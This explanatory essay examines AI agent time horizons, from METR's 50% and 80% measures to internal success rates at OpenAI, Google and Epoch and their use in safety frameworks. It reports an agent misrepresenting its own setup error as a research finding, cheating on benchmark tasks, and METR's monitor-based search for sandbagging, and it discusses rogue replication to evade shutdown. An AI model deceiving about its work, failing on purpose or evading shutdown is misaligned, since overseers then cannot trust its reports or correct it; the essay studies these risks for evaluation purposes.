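| unlimited | 64% | none |

Every retry on a task the agent can't do is another chance for a wrong answer to get past the checker, and with unlimited attempts one eventually will. The formula leaves this out, so it would put the accepted work at 91% correct however many retries the agent got. A sensible rule is to allow one or two retries and then give the task to a person.

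The stages of a job aren't independent either, and this can mean that an agent completes more jobs than its average success rate per stage suggests. Suppose an agent averages 80% per stage because it gets every stage right on half of its projects and 60% of stages right on the other half. Without any checking, it would complete half of its 20-stage projects, far more than the 1% in the table. Raising the average success rate to the 20th power gives too low an estimate when some projects are much easier for the agent than others.

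Evaluators also need to measure *d*, which they can do by planting errors like those the agent makes and counting how many the checker finds. If it finds 45 out of 50, the best estimate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 97%. Across that range, the agent with an 80% success rate has a 35% to 85% chance of getting all 20 stages right.

AI checkers may do much worse on work that calls for judgement than on code that can be checked by running it. In tests for METR's November 2026 update, models scored philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they did worse than humans. A value of *d* measured on code shouldn't be used in a calculation about research plans or legal advice.

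### For and against the 50% horizon

METR uses a 50% reliability level mainly because it can measure that level best. In a research note for METR, Barry fitted a range of reasonable curves to Claude Opus 4.6's results. Across these curves, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public, about 15% of the suite, also generally changed 80% horizons more than 50% horizons. Among the 50% horizons, the main exception was Opus 4.6's, which fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes.

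Kwa also points out that the 2025 study was about the growth rate. Its most important results were the slope of the long-run trend and the date when agents would reach a horizon of one working month. He calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought/robustness check". The choice of reliability level made almost no difference to the slope.

Critics care more about what a user can learn from the number. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects to METR's description of its measure as the length of tasks that agents can complete. He thinks METR measures whether AI can sometimes complete contrived tasks, and he also distrusts the stated lengths of those tasks. He notes that the 80% horizons grow at a similar rate but are much shorter, and he thinks readers risk overinterpreting even those.

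The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because Kwa also rejects using a 50% horizon to decide which tasks to delegate. They still disagree about which number to publish most prominently, given that many readers will use it to decide what to delegate.

Headlining the 80% horizon instead of the 50% horizon wouldn't solve the problem. METR calculates both from the same two-parameter curve, so the 80% horizon isn't a separate measurement. Kwa warns that getting better at long tasks can even lower an agent's 80% horizon, because those successes flatten the curve. 80% is also no more likely than 50% to be the reliability level a particular job needs.

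The argument that 50% is the best-measured level has also weakened as agents have improved. METR calls horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable on its 1.1 suite. An agent with a 50% horizon in that range probably has an 80% horizon of a few hours, where evaluators have more results to check the curve against.

A 50% threshold remains a reasonable choice for tracking progress. Someone deciding what to delegate should start from the length of the task and ask how often the agent succeeds at that length. For example, a firm with two-hour jobs to delegate can compare the agent's observed success rate on two-hour tasks with the rate its own costs require.

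### How far the 80% horizon trails

If the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate, agents reach any given task length at 80% reliability a fixed time after they reach it at 50%. This lag is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between the two horizons:

lag = doubling time × log₂(*T50*/*T80*)

A fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is 2.3 doublings, or about 8 months at the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reported in late 2026. If GPT-6 Astra's work week is a 50% horizon, agents would reach an 80% horizon of a work week about 8 months after the model's release. The table compares this rate with the 196-day doubling time that METR (2026) found for the period since 2019.

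| 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon | Lag, doubling every 3.6 months | Lag, doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 months | 13 months |
| 5 | 8 months | 15 months |
| 6 | 9 months | 17 months |
| 11 | 12 months | 22 months |

The last row is close to METR's corrected figures for Opus 4.6, which are a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. If the ratio between the two horizons really were growing, their trends would stop being parallel. For example, if the ratio rose from 5 to 11 over a year in which the 50% horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, the 50% horizon would grow tenfold but the 80% horizon only 4.6-fold, which is one doubling every five and a half months.

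Errors in the human times probably exaggerate the ratio of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Errors of this size tend to raise the 50% horizons of the strongest models and lower 80% horizons. To correct for this, he roughly estimates that 50% horizons should be cut by 30% and 80% horizons raised by 20%, though he can't rule out that the errors have no effect at either level. These corrections would reduce Opus 4.6's ratio from about 11 to about 6.4.

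The evidence for parallel trends is also weaker than it looks. Barry's shared steepness would make the trends parallel even if agents' reliability on short tasks had stopped improving relative to their success on long ones.

In the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, an 80% horizon can change several-fold with almost no gain in ability, and the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons changes with it. But in the simpler of their two models, moving from 50% to 80% success takes the same gain in ability at every task length, so the lag in months stays constant as long as ability rises steadily. A ratio measured in the flat stretch is therefore a poor basis for calculating the lag.

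Release dates allow a more direct estimate of the lag. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Opus 4.6, released a year later, had an 80% horizon of slightly more than an hour. The lag for one-hour tasks was therefore about a year, or less if another model reached a one-hour 80% horizon before Opus 4.6. METR estimates that horizons for recent models were doubling every three to four months. At that rate, a fivefold ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons implies a lag of 7 to 10 months. Eight months is a reasonable central guess for the current lag, but a year would not be surprising.

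A lag calculated from past growth also assumes that growth continues at the same rate. If progress slowed to one doubling every 196 days after agents reached a task length at 50% reliability, they would take 15 months to reach the same length at 80%.

### Comparing agents with people

A fixed reliability level doesn't account for how often people succeed at the same task. Extending METR's curve for its human testers far beyond the tasks they attempted gives them about a 7% chance of completing a task that takes one working month. By that standard, an agent would be far better than people at such tasks long before it had a 50% horizon of a month. But on a routine job that staff get right 99% of the time, an agent with an 80% success rate would be a poor replacement.

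One proposal would replace the fixed reliability level with people's own success rate at each task length. The *human-relative horizon* is the longest task length at which the agent succeeds at least as often as people do. Evaluators fit one logistic curve to the agent's results and another to the human results, then find the length at which the curves cross. For GPT-5 and METR's testers, the curves cross at about four and a half hours, well beyond GPT-5's 50% horizon. Both succeed on roughly 35% of tasks of that length.

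This horizon is very sensitive to the human data. If the two curves are nearly parallel, a small change in either can move the crossing point a long way. The third column below uses the actual performance of METR's testers. The last column assumes that better-motivated testers would have succeeded on 50% of 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22% that METR's fitted curve gives.

| Model | 50% horizon | Human-relative horizon, METR's testers | Human-relative horizon, stronger testers |
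|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 4 h 29 min | about 28 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 53 min | 7 h 20 min | 39 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | over 800,000 years | 36 min |

Opus 4.5's curve has nearly the same slope as the testers' curve, so the two barely converge. The 800,000-year horizon only means that Opus 4.5 did better than these testers at every task length METR could test. With the stronger testers, its horizon drops to 36 minutes and it falls slightly behind GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. By comparison, when ErnestScribbler counted the testers' failed attempts as evidence about task length, the agents' ordinary horizons rose by at most 47%.

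The assumption of stronger testers is plausible, since some of METR's testers failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. On AXRP, Rein gave the example of a tester who has never used the tool a task depends on. He added that if evaluators measured difficulty by people's success rate, the result would depend heavily on who attempted the tasks.

Witkin also criticizes the recorded times. METR recruited the 140 HCAST testers mainly through its employees' professional networks, and he estimates that each task has about three successful times. METR paid the testers $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, which he argues gave most of them a reason to work slowly. An ordinary time horizon depends only on the times of people who succeeded, but a human-relative horizon also depends on how many people failed, so errors in either can affect it.

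Evaluators can avoid the crossing point by comparing agents and people at a single task length. To reliably distinguish a 90% success rate from an 80% one, they would need about 200 attempts by agents and 200 by people, each on a different task. For five-hour tasks, the human attempts would take around 1,000 hours of skilled work, or two fifths of all the human work behind METR's original suite. The participants should be people who would otherwise do the job, and they should have a fixed time limit and pay that rewards correct work.

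An agent can compare well with people and still be unsafe to leave unsupervised. A clerk who makes one wrong payment in a thousand may notice the mistake the next morning, while an agent with the same error rate could repeat it across thousands of accounts overnight. An employer choosing between the two also needs to know how much harm each one's failures would do.

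## Comparing benchmark horizons with success on real work

Even a perfectly measured benchmark horizon can mislead an employer, because real work may be messier or harder to score than the benchmark's tasks. To check the horizon, the employer needs a record of the tasks staff gave to agents, including how long each would have taken a person, whether the result was good enough, and whether anyone helped the agent. The employer can then compare the success rate at each task length with the rate the benchmark predicts.

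OpenAI has published figures of this kind for its own research staff, and they are far below what METR's horizons would predict.

| Human time | OpenAI's agents without help, October 2026 | Predicted from an 11.3-hour horizon | Predicted from a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 46% | 77% | 91% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 35% | 64% | 84% |

The 11.3-hour horizon is METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 40-hour horizon is the work week reported for GPT-6 Astra, assuming it is a 50% horizon. Both predictions use the logarithmic midpoint of each band (about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes) and assume the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. With a curve as flat as Claude Opus 4.6's, the last column would be 80% and 74%, still about twice what OpenAI observed on the longer tasks.

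### OpenAI's record of delegated tasks

The October figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026. OpenAI had described its approach in an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, published on 6 September 2026. For that earlier report, an AI agent classified the outcomes of tasks that staff had given to coding agents, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a human would take. "Researcher" meant anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

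OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could change the success rate substantially. If 30 out of 100 tasks have an uncertain outcome and 46% of the other 70 succeed, the success rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 32% to 62%, depending on how many of the uncertain tasks succeeded. Uncertain outcomes may also be most common in open-ended work, where it is hardest to tell whether a task succeeded.

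The November report used an updated method to compare October with March. The first two rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the other two come from a logistic curve fitted to those figures.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success without help, 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success without help, 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

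The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months. The implied 80% horizon hardly changed, but that estimate is unreliable because it lies far below the shortest task in either band. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and at 37% it would be under 10 minutes. Success rates on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes would show much more reliably whether the 80% horizon changed than a curve fitted through two longer bands.

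Success also varied widely with the type of work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that between 1 August and 18 October agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of tasks writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. If the two kinds of task were equally long, the curves fitted above would give monitoring a horizon 11 to 39 times as long as the horizon for writing that code.

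#### What the researchers chose to delegate

OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise since March doesn't measure ability alone. The difference in success rates between types of work shows how large this effect could be. If monitoring made up 10% of the tasks and serving code the rest, the overall success rate would be 30%. If monitoring rose to 40%, the overall rate would rise to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

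OpenAI's September report provides some evidence of such a shift. Monitoring and technical help were among the uses that had grown most notably since January, measured by the amount of text the agents produced. But the report also found that staff were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which could lower the success rate if those tasks are harder than others of the same length. Together, these changes could raise or lower the success rate.

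Researchers' choices about which tasks to delegate also affect the success rate in any single month. Researchers who know what agents are good at will keep the other tasks for themselves, so agents would probably do worse on a random sample of research work than on the tasks they receive. A researcher might also give an agent a task it is unlikely to complete, because trying takes little effort. This would lower the success rate without making the agent less useful.

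#### Success with help

An *intervention* is a person's correction or redirection of an agent during a task. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. Evaluators should count successes with and without interventions separately, because an agent that finishes a job after being corrected may have saved its user hours but hasn't shown that it can do the job alone.

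If the same share held in October, the 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded without help would be less than half of all successes, so more than 70% of these tasks would have succeeded with or without help. This estimate is rough, because OpenAI had changed its method and agents may have needed less help by October. Still, a developer could honestly report a success rate of 35% or 70% for the same agents, depending on whether it counted successes with help.

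Counting interventions doesn't show how much they mattered. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* said the tasks "required" an intervention, but OpenAI said they "involved" one. Some agents might have recovered without the correction, and some corrections may have been a single sentence. To find out how much supervision the work needs, a company would have to record how long each intervention took and let some runs continue without one.

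Agents can be valuable without being able to work alone. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would hypothetically give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October. Running time shows how much the researchers use agents, but it includes time agents spend stuck in loops.

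### Google's internal data

Alongside its October 2026 model, Gemini 4 Argon, Google published information about how its staff use AI. Ramez Naam (2026) used this information in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to estimate an internal 80% horizon. His published ratios imply horizons of about 9 minutes for Google and 12 minutes for OpenAI.

The similar results make it less likely that the short horizon comes only from a quirk of OpenAI's tasks. But they aren't strong independent confirmation, because internal records at both companies can share problems such as vague requests and errors in estimating human time.

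Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some components of AI research and development while humans remained involved. It found no significant acceleration of the whole process. These findings are consistent with a short internal horizon, but they don't provide a success rate at any task length.

### Epoch's test against an employee's standard

Epoch AI, the research group behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, tested models on its own work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research, instead of analysing past requests. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged the results by the standards they would apply to a human employee. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in the October round, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*.

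Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count only a score of 100% as good enough to automate a task, and they would have rejected all of these results or sent them back for revision. An average score of 65% is therefore very different from a 65% success rate, which would mean Epoch could have used about seven of the 11 results unchanged.

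The requirements agents missed were often the important ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models' abilities. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart cluttered with too much information. Agents generally did better on coding and data analysis than on work that required judgement or learning a pattern from examples.

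Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on Epoch's index.

Because the test is so small, a model that fails all 11 tasks could still have a true success rate as high as 24% on similar work, at 95% confidence. Epoch had also removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch has since partly automated that work. Removing tasks once AI can do them keeps a test difficult but makes automation look further away than it is.

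Converting Epoch's result into a time horizon would require knowing how success varied with task length. But the result is better evidence than a time horizon of whether an organisation like Epoch could hand these particular jobs to AI.

### Automatic scoring and expert review

METR's own research also suggests that its horizons overstate performance on ordinary work. In follow-up studies, agents' performance dropped substantially when METR scored the whole result rather than relying on automatic scoring. Even when code produces the right output, a reviewer might reject it because it lacks documentation, is hard to maintain, or doesn't fit the rest of the project.

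A modest rejection rate could greatly shorten an agent's horizon. The earlier example agent has a 50% horizon of five hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. If experts rejected one in five of the results that passed the automatic checks, at every task length, its 50% horizon would fall to about 2 hours 45 minutes. It would have no 80% horizon, because experts would accept only 80% of its work even if every result passed the checks.

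Expert review is expensive, and reviewers may disagree about what is good enough. A reviewer may also reject code over a style issue that takes a minute to fix. Studies would be better if they recorded why the reviewer rejected the work and how long the repair took, so that readers could tell a formatting mistake from a wrong solution.

Some work, such as designing a new AI evaluation, may have no good automatic score. In its November 2026 tests, METR asked models to design evaluations, and staff scored the results. Newsroom America reports that METR employees considered none of the evaluations useful. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. The ratings show improvement on work that requires judgement, but they don't measure how many hours of such work a model can do.

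#### Messier tasks and other domains

In its original horizon study, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. None of the tasks it rated was as messy as writing a good research paper. An employer whose tasks involve conflicting instructions or irreversible mistakes should expect a shorter horizon than METR's, but can't reliably calculate how much shorter from the messiness ratings.

The domain matters even more. METR found similar exponential growth in several other domains, but the horizons at any given time were very different. An employer therefore shouldn't apply a horizon measured on software tasks to legal work without testing, even if both tasks would take a person two hours.

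OpenAI's success rates for monitoring and serving code suggest that horizons can differ widely even within AI development. An average horizon for "AI research" would be too low for monitoring and too high for serving code.

### Naam's comparison

Naam argues that well-known charts of AI progress greatly overestimate the length of research tasks that agents can complete in practice. He compares the internal data from OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons estimated from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, the internal horizons are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The benchmark-based estimates for matching models are a little over six hours, which is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

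Naam also gives larger ratios. The internal horizons are shorter than those in the original AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of very rapid AI progress, by factors of 111 and 114. An estimate of the longest horizon of any model on 1 September is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. He adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

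Naam credits METR with working on the problem and doesn't accuse it of bad faith. He thinks benchmarks favour tasks with clear right answers because those are the easiest to score. He recommends giving more weight to data from real work now that some companies publish it.

An addendum to his post discusses the objections that the index may be a poor measure, that some of the tasks may be impossible, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. The comparison also depends on how human time is defined and how the mix of tasks changes.

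#### Converting an index into hours

The index combines results from many benchmarks, so its overall score may not match a model's ability in software. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Converting the overall scores into software horizons would therefore rank the two models in the wrong order.

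Turning a score into hours also assumes that equal steps on the index are equal steps in ability. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores can rank models but can't show how many times better one is than another. If so, a ratio such as 33 depends heavily on the conversion formula.

METR's later result for GPT-6 Astra provides a rough check that doesn't use the index. It suggests an 80% horizon between three hours and one working day, which is 15 to 40 times the 12 minutes that Naam estimates for OpenAI. So if OpenAI's staff used agents about as capable as Astra, the conversion can't explain most of the 33-fold gap.

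The 133-fold gap is much weaker evidence because it relies on an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, at least three times what METR's result suggests for Astra. Another model may have had a horizon that long, but comparing it with OpenAI's internal data would not separate the effect of real work from the difference between the models.

#### Whose hours the two figures use

METR times people who are new to a task, while an estimate for a request inside a company may be for someone who already knows the code. In METR's small comparison on its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If OpenAI's estimates are for an experienced employee, a 12-minute task would take a newcomer about one to three and a half hours, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to about two- to sevenfold.

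This could be the most important correction, but it is very uncertain. OpenAI describes its bands only as the time a human would take, and the multiplier comes from a few repairs that needed more background than METR's benchmark tasks. OpenAI could test the idea by having newcomers and experienced staff do a sample of its delegated tasks.

The correction doesn't help an employer who wants to replace experienced staff, because the experienced person's time is the right one to use. For that employer, METR's figure would still be much too optimistic.

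#### Impossible and underspecified requests

Benchmark designers try to remove impossible tasks, but a researcher may ask an agent for something without knowing that the necessary data doesn't exist, or leave out a detail that the agent has no way to learn. Such requests count as failures in an internal record, however capable the agent is.

A small share of impossible requests can shorten an 80% horizon considerably, just as a small share of faulty benchmark tasks can. The table shows the horizons that OpenAI's October figures would imply if various shares of the requests at every length were impossible and the agents had attempted only the rest. The last column compares each horizon with the 6.6-hour benchmark horizon implied by Naam's ratio.

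| Impossible requests | Implied 80% horizon on the rest | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| none | 16 minutes | 24-fold |
| 10% | 26 minutes | 15-fold |
| 20% | 44 minutes | 9-fold |
| 40% | 2 h 25 min | 2.7-fold |
| 50% | 4 h 30 min | 1.5-fold |

The gap in the first row is smaller than Naam's because the curve through OpenAI's two bands gives 16 minutes instead of 12. Impossible requests could plausibly explain a large part of the gap, but about half of the requests would have to be impossible to explain nearly all of it. OpenAI may already have removed some impossible requests when it excluded uncertain outcomes.

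When a request is underspecified, a good employee would often ask what was missing or work it out from earlier conversations. If an agent fails because it doesn't ask, that failure is important evidence about how well it would work in an office. An employer should therefore exclude from the comparison requests that a competent member of staff also couldn't complete, but keep those that were only unclear.

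#### The changing task mix

Naam's claim that the gap is growing depends on OpenAI's staff giving agents similar work throughout. Growth in the internal horizon would understate agents' improvement if researchers responded to better agents by assigning harder tasks of the same length, and overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents fail.

Support for this claim also depends on the reliability level. In the curves fitted to OpenAI's March and October figures, the 80% horizon grew by about 30% over seven months, which supports Naam. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling every five months. That growth is still substantial, though slower than the 3.6-month doubling time Faisal gives for METR's benchmark.

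#### Differences between companies

Naam used little or no Anthropic data because, he complains, the company hasn't published anything as detailed as OpenAI has. If Anthropic's agents were much better than its competitors', the data from OpenAI and Google would understate what the best agents can do. Fable 5.1's lead on software benchmarks gives this objection some support.

Epoch's test is evidence against a very large lead. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied on Epoch's work in October, and neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met the employee standard in November. The test covers only a few tasks at one organisation, so it can't rule out a larger difference in software or AI research.

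Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. According to The Rundown AI, "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Anthropic weights tasks by human working time. This figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 46%, so the lower number doesn't mean that Anthropic's agents are less capable. Anthropic's figure is a share of all that work, partly rated by Claude, whereas OpenAI's is a success rate on tasks that staff had chosen to delegate.

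### Running a fairer comparison

A company could avoid many of these problems by saving a fixed set of past requests and running each new agent on them. The set should include only requests that an employee eventually completed, so that none is impossible. For each request, the company should restore the files to their original state, give the agent any background the employee had, and make sure the agent can't find the finished solution.

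The employee's recorded time shows how long a task takes someone who knows the work. A few newcomers could repeat some of the tasks to show how to convert that time to the hours METR uses. The agent should then attempt each task without help, and the person who originally requested the work should decide whether the result is acceptable, without being told whether an AI or a colleague produced it.

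Choosing only completed requests leaves out feasible tasks that staff abandoned because they were too hard. The company should sample from all completed work, not only tasks that someone delegated to an agent. It should also add new requests over time and report them separately, because developers may train later models on the old ones.

A success rate measured on fifty different tasks of about the same length would have a typical error of seven percentage points. That is too imprecise to tell 80% from 85%, but precise enough to detect a gap as large as the one between OpenAI's 46% and the 77% or 91% predicted from METR's horizons.

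## Setting and testing autonomy thresholds in safety frameworks

AI developers publish safety frameworks that list *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they say a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, recommends that developers whose models can automate AI research protect those models from theft, even by the most capable states. Setting thresholds in advance makes it harder for a company to change what it counts as dangerous once it has a model to sell.

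A threshold also has to leave some warning time, because models improve between rounds of testing. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included a sixfold "scaling buffer" so that a model that passed the tests would still be safe after much more training. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence.

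### Ruling out a danger and claiming an ability

Safety testers usually try to rule out a capability, whereas employers need to confirm that an agent has it. An agent can therefore perform well enough to trigger safeguards but far too poorly to do the job.

METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a record at the time. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder. If a framework required safeguards for agents able to do four-hour software tasks, the developer of Opus 4.5 couldn't claim that the model was too weak to need them, because the curve through those two horizons gives it a 53% chance of success on such tasks. But a firm that needed four-hour tasks done properly 80% of the time would have to turn the model down.

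Ruling out a danger can require showing that the success rate is far below 50%. Someone who can make 100 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, will almost certainly succeed at least once. Being fairly sure that 1,000 attempts would all fail requires a test of more than 58,000 tasks, as many as for 1,000 unattended payments, and nobody can run that many long tasks.

Evaluators test something easier than the dangerous task. If an agent can't do an entry-level researcher's job, it presumably can't replace a whole research department. This argument works well while agents fail the easier test. Once an agent passes, evaluators can no longer use the argument to show that it is safe, but they still don't know whether it is dangerous.

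The purpose of the test also determines how to treat doubtful data.

| Choice | Ruling out a danger | Claiming the agent can do a job |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with cheating | Count as successes unless reviewers find that the agent lacked the ability | Count as failures |
| Tasks that look faulty | Leave out | Leave out only after checking successes as carefully as failures |
| Attempts | As many as a misuser could afford | As many as the job allows, often one |
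| Scaffold | The strongest available | The one the employer will use |
| Confidence interval | Use the upper limit | Use the lower limit |

A developer that gets these choices wrong can underestimate its model's abilities and so pass its own safety test. Anthropic's 2024 review also found that some of the company's evaluations had lacked basic techniques for eliciting a model's best performance, such as choosing the best of several attempts, though the company thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

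### How METR turned dangers into horizon limits

In its 2025 reports on OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used time horizons to rule out two dangers. One was AI R&D automation, which METR defined as AI making AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or otherwise setting off a rapid intelligence explosion. The other was *rogue replication*, in which AI systems acquire the resources they need to run independently of people and evade shutdown. Both could happen inside a company before it releases a model, so METR also wanted to rule them out for the models OpenAI might develop next.

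The GPT-5 report covered future models that improved on GPT-5 by no more than GPT-5 had improved on its predecessor, o3. METR later saw that this was close to circular, since it limited the improvement in question. METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max instead covered the next six months of development, assuming no exceptional breakthrough or increase in computing power.

The calculation had four steps:

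1. METR measured the model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. (It later published a slightly higher figure.)
2. It resampled its data many times, each time estimating both the horizon and the growth rate of OpenAI's models.
3. It projected each estimate forward as if the model had existed 60 days earlier, because OpenAI might have been using something similar internally before the release.
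4. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections. For April 2026, this was 13 hours 25 minutes.

METR then allowed for other reasonable projection methods and set an upper limit of 20 hours, based partly on confidential information from OpenAI. This was more than seven times the measured horizon. METR expected the corresponding 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long, or five hours.

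METR judged that a 50% horizon of 20 hours and an 80% horizon of five hours are both below what either danger would require. At the first level, agents would still fail more than half of the tasks longer than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it. At the second, they would fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks, such as building a strong player for an unfamiliar board game.

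#### Why a tenfold speed-up needs high reliability

METR argued that a tenfold speed-up would require engineering to be almost fully automated, because reviewing an AI's code in detail probably takes more than 10% of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas. The earlier calculation for reviewed work shows how the success rate enters. If reviewing takes a fraction *r* of the original working time and a person redoes every failure, the largest possible speed-up at a success rate of *p* is:

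1 / (*r* + 1 − *p*)

With an 80% success rate, the speed-up can't exceed fivefold, even if reviewing takes no time. If reviewing takes 10% of the original time, the limit is 3.3-fold. A tenfold speed-up needs, for example, a 95% success rate and reviewing that takes 5% of the original time. On this model, an 80% horizon of any length is weak evidence that a tenfold speed-up is close.

The model does not hold if agents can reliably check and redo their own work. People would then need to handle only the few remaining failures, and an 80% success rate per attempt might be enough.

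METR also relied on the gap between performance on benchmarks and on ordinary work. Agents that could solve many hour-long programming tasks were making catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although the best agents already had 50% horizons of about an hour. METR therefore treated the horizon as a rough upper limit on what an agent could do in practice. That was reasonable for 2025, but it rested on experience with past agents, and the gap might be smaller for later ones.

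The argument about rogue replication was looser. An agent trying to survive on its own would face police and fraud investigators, and METR expected this to require much more complex and reliable work than its benchmark tasks do, but didn't calculate how much more. Those tasks have no active opponents, so a horizon measured on them is weak evidence of how long an agent could keep operating against one.

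### The margin for unmeasured ability

METR checked whether its standard method had made GPT-5.1-Codex-Max look weaker than it was.

| Treatment | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 2 h 42 min |
| Leave out seven apparently faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| Count cheating as success | about 3 h 50 min |
| Both changes | about 5 h 15 min |

The last estimate had an interval of 2 to 17.4 hours, which METR considered still far from concerning. But this was the model's ability at the time, while the 20-hour limit was for models six months later. METR's projection had multiplied the standard estimate by five, and multiplying 5 hours 15 minutes by five gives about 26 hours, which is over the limit. Although METR had good reasons not to combine the adjustments this way, the margin was smaller than a factor of seven suggests. METR considered the cheating unambiguous, and GPT-5's horizon rose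 just as much without the faulty tasks.

Other checks were more reassuring. With OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, the horizon was under an hour, so METR's scaffold wasn't holding the model back. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. To test whether the suite could measure a longer horizon, METR constructed a hypothetical agent that matched whichever real agent did best on each task. This agent had a horizon of about 10 hours, or more than 15 without the faulty tasks.

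METR also tested a program that tells people when and where to go stargazing and a text adventure game, each of which it estimated would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours to write. The model and an earlier version of it failed all five attempts at each task. Five failures are weak evidence that an agent can't do a task, because an agent with a 45% chance of success would fail five times in a row about 5% of the time.

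Finally, an agent could hide its ability by failing on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. METR examined 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning and found no sign of this. For part of the search, METR used an AI monitor that had previously caught 79% of artificial examples. METR also relied on, but didn't verify, OpenAI's statements that the company hadn't suppressed the relevant abilities or trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. OpenAI had the right to approve the report before publication.

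### Whether later models have passed the limits

On METR's usual estimates, later models stayed below the 20-hour limit until autumn 2026. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 11.3 hours when cheating was counted as failure. GPT-6 Astra's horizon was reported as a work week, which is twice the limit if that is a 50% horizon.

The upper limit of the interval is the right figure for ruling out a danger, and by that measure models passed 20 hours much earlier. The upper limit was 66 hours for Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and 40 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Within about four months of its report, METR could no longer use its horizon measurements to show that the strongest public models were below the level it had judged safe. This was partly because METR's newer task suite produced longer horizons for recent models. METR had also made its projection for OpenAI's models,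 whereas Opus 4.6 is Anthropic's.

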